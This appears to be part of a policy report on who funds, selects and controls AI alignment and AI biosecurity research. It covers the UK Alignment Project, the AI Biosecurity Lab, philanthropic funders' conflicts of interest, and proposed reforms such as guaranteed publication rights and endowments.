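The Alignment Project pools money from companies, governments and philanthropies, and is managed by a public body, the UK AI Security Institute. It funds research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend, so only its design is relevant here. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also names Anthropic, Microsoft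 and Amazon among its funders. It does not list Google, but a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the project's seven-member advisory board.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff helped the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 received funding. Staff who had helped a team did not sit on the final panel, which sensibly kept them from voting for projects they had helped to write.

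The companies still have some say, because under the UK AI Security Institute's guidance each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI apparently chose not to do so. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that OpenAI's money has no influence on selection and only lets the project fund more proposals that reviewers have already approved. A company that pays after the ranking can't change it, but can still look at the list before deciding whether to pay.

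The project also publishes an example contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement* used by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department. Other funders may use different terms. Under the DSIT agreement, researchers own their results and may spend grant money on publishing them, and the department cannot veto papers. Confidential information is defined broadly enough to include anything developed during the project, but researchers must keep secret only what belongs to the department. Their own results therefore seem to be exempt, though a university might want written confirmation.

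The department has much more power to stop a project than to stop a paper from being published. It reviews each grant monthly, and either side can end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice. The department can also demand its money back if an employee of the grantee brings it "into disrepute". A government that disliked the direction of a study could therefore end it before there was anything to publish.

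The project's future is also uncertain. The February press release mentioned a second round that summer, but applications are closed. *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's website for the programme, calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. It will be an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help. The companies' share is not cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government did not name a director, site or start date, or say how many years its £100 million has to last.

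The credits are probably worth less than their face value, because the companies set the prices and the lab can spend each company's credits only on that company's products. But they do save the lab money if it would have bought the same services anyway.

The lab will first try to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Neither task requires it to judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are dangerous, so the conflict of interest is mild for now. If the lab later assessed whether those models are dangerous, up to two thirds of its announced resources would come from the companies it was judging. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities, but has not said whether the committee will choose projects.

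### Coefficient Giving and the Hewlett Foundation

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. Much of its biosecurity programme, such as stockpiling masks and cleaning indoor air, has little to do with AI. Its staff set the priorities, invite proposals of up to 500 words and investigate the promising ones.

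For AI, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* prioritises safeguards that withstand attack and tests convincing enough to "unambiguously prompt action". It suggests an organisation that would regularly check whether a well-resourced group could get around the leading AI companies' safeguards. Other suggested projects would test whether models help experts make dangerous pathogens, or measure how quickly downloadable models are catching up with the best ones. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call suggested nothing as pointed as regular attacks on particular companies' safeguards, which could embarrass those companies. The difference is one of degree, since both funders wanted tamper-resistant safeguards and tests of dangerous abilities.

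The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation made a single grant of $3.4 million to the University of Virginia in September 2026. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the researchers want to know how well benchmark scores predict what a person can do with a model. They plan to recruit about 150 biology students and randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either an AI model or a web search. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will then carry out the protocols using harmless organisms, without knowing which students had AI help.

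Because the same professionals will do the lab work for all participants, the team can tell whether failures come from bad instructions or poor lab technique, which was hard to do in Active Site's trial. The team will also test whether it can remove risky knowledge from a model without making the model less useful, a topic that none of the titles in the AI Safety Fund's second round mentions. The grant is nearly six times the maximum allowed under the fund's biosecurity call.

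| Fund or grant | Source and size | Who sets topics | Who selects | Who can delay publication | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | $12 million since 2023, from four companies and philanthropists | Meridian's calls; now the Forum | Unnamed reviewers | Unknown | None promised |
| OpenAI's 14 grants | $1 million plus credits | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI credits |
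| OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio | $17.2 million | Not stated; detection only | OpenAI Foundation | Not the funder, by SecureBio's account | Not part of the grant |
| Alignment Project | £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropies | UK AI Security Institute | Expert reviewers and a board; funders may also score | No veto in the example contract | Computing and some credits |
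| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million of public money; up to £200 million in company credits and help | The government, at first | Not announced | Not announced | OpenAI and Anthropic; possibly Google DeepMind |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $100 million expected in 2026, for all biosecurity | Its staff | Its staff | No terms in the call | None offered |
| Hewlett grant | $3.4 million | Not stated | Hewlett Foundation | Not stated | Not stated |

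### Whether the AI Safety Fund is too small

When the fund launched in 2023, reporters pointed out that its $10 million was small compared with what its contributors were spending on AI. Microsoft had reportedly agreed that year to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, a thousand times as much.

The fund now looks small even beside its contributors' other spending on safety. OpenAI led a $15 million investment in one biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, in November 2025 (The Star, *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, 2025). The OpenAI Foundation has since been finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society withstand the risks of AI, and expects to invest over $1 billion across its programmes within a year (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). The Alignment Project is about three times the AI Safety Fund's size, but Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK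 Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questions whether even such spending can keep pace with the industry's growth.

One reply is that good tests are cheap. The virology test probably cost well under $1 million, and it has reached both developers and policymakers. The companies can also cite their own safety research, though a company's study of its own model does not replace an outsider's.

These replies hold for benchmarks but not for trials with people. The fund's entire $12 million would pay for six trials like Active Site's, or three projects like the one in Virginia. The fund also seems to have turned down many proposals. If the 100 or more teams in its second round asked for as much as the average winner received, they requested about $47 million in total, nine times what the fund gave out. Many of those proposals may have been weak, but the Alignment Project had approved but unfunded proposals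 when OpenAI joined. At the project's average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would cover 12 of them.

The size of grants also affects researchers' independence. The nonprofit that gave the pool $1 million, since renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has given one of the pool's grantees 17 times that amount directly. A researcher worried about future funding therefore has more reason to avoid displeasing the Foundation than those who run the pool. A joint fund's rules protect only the money that passes through it, so they offer little protection if companies route only a small share of their research money that way.

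### Conflicts in philanthropic money

Philanthropic funding also has conflicts of interest. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving is further from the industry, but most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, as did Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, who are partners of the AI Safety Fund. Even donors who plan to give away all their shares have a reason to want the share price to rise, because they could then give more.

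There is little sign that this stake sets Coefficient Giving's agenda, since its call invites researchers to attack the safeguards of leading AI companies, presumably including Anthropic's. The call's suggestions on law focus on DNA suppliers and mention AI only briefly, probably because Coefficient Giving funds AI policy through other programmes rather than because of the stake.

Concentration of funding is arguably a bigger problem than shareholding. Coefficient Giving has probably been the largest private funder of work on catastrophic biological risks, so researchers have reason to adopt its view of which risks matter. If its staff are wrong about that, smaller funders may not have enough money to correct the mistake. Open Philanthropy's list of past grants, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $570,000 for SecureBio's early-warning project, and SecureBio has also received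 money from the AI Safety Fund, Sentinel Bio and the OpenAI Foundation. With that many backers, it can risk displeasing one of them. But when several funders support the same group, the field has less variety than one would expect from the number of funders.

The Hewlett grant is therefore valuable partly because it brings in another donor. The foundation's money comes from William Hewlett, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, and his family. The foundation has no publicly known stake in an AI developer comparable to Moskovitz's, although its endowment may well include technology shares.

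### Dependence on the companies' models

Researchers need a developer's permission to use its newest model before release, or a version with its biological filters off, regardless of who funds the research.

When OpenAI announced its contribution to the Alignment Project, it said leading developers are in a "unique position" to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing. Philanthropic money can't remove that advantage. The Virginia team, for example, has no known company funding for its trial, but without special permission it can test only the versions of models that companies sell.

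Companies can also decide which kinds of research get access. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to projects that OpenAI approves. The AI Biosecurity Lab will get access to OpenAI's models through this programme. OpenAI has a sound reason to vet users, because a model that helps design a vaccine might also help design a pathogen. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give defenders an advantage and that this requires "trusted access". But the programme invites only defensive projects, so it has no obvious place for a researcher who wants to show that GPT-Rosalind is dangerous.

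This dependence on developers is worst for the studies most likely to embarrass them, and no arrangement of grant money removes it. A laboratory that uses AI to analyse outbreaks has some protection from competition, because it can switch from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's if OpenAI becomes difficult to work with. A researcher who is testing OpenAI's safeguards has to use OpenAI's models.

### Proposals for stronger separation

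The Forum could publish the AI Safety Fund's grant agreement, as the British government has done with its example contract. This would be the cheapest reform, costing almost nothing, and would show who can delay a paper. The best objection is that publishing bad terms doesn't improve them, and research on disclosure in medicine gives little reason to expect that readers would adjust for them.

A larger change would be to let a public body choose the projects. Companies could keep paying, as they do in the Alignment Project, but would no longer score applications. This would mostly require staff time, since the UK AI Security Institute planned for its shortlisted teams to spend four weeks working with an adviser. Public selection need not be slow, since the institute announced its winners about five months after its deadline, while the AI Safety Fund took almost eleven. The strongest argument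 against public selection is that governments want things from AI companies too. British officials who had accepted £100 million in credits from OpenAI might be reluctant to fund research that could embarrass the company.

An endowment would address the fear that contributors will stop paying after an unwelcome result. With a 4% annual return after inflation, a fund would need $125 million to spend $5 million a year indefinitely, about ten times what the AI Safety Fund has had. A fund that spent everything over five years would need only about $25 million. The contributors could afford either, as the OpenAI Foundation alone expects to invest $1 billion in a year. But an endowment would also protect a bad manager, as secure funding did at the tobacco companies' Council for Tobacco Research, so the companies would have to give up control of the fund before endowing it.

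Every grant agreement could guarantee the right to publish. Researchers might be free to publish 60 days after sending the fund a draft, unless reviewers with no ties to the companies found a serious hazard. The fund would then have to announce that it had withheld something. If three reviewers spent two days on each of ten projects a year, at $1,500 a day, the reviews would cost $90,000, less than 2% of a $5 million budget. In biology, however, even the announcement could help an attacker by confirming that a dangerous method exists. The reviewers could delay the announcement, but outsiders would then have to trust the reviewers' decision without knowing it had been made.

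None of these reforms would give a researcher access to an unreleased model. That would require the contributing companies to promise in advance that any approved project could test their latest models with the filters off. Developers would have to spend engineering time on each test and risk bad news just before a launch, and some might leave the fund instead. The most serious objection is security, because an attacker would most like to have a capable model without biological filters, and every extra laboratory with access is another place to steal it from. A government institute could limit the number of people involved by running the tests on its own premises, but researchers would then need permission from both the government and the company.
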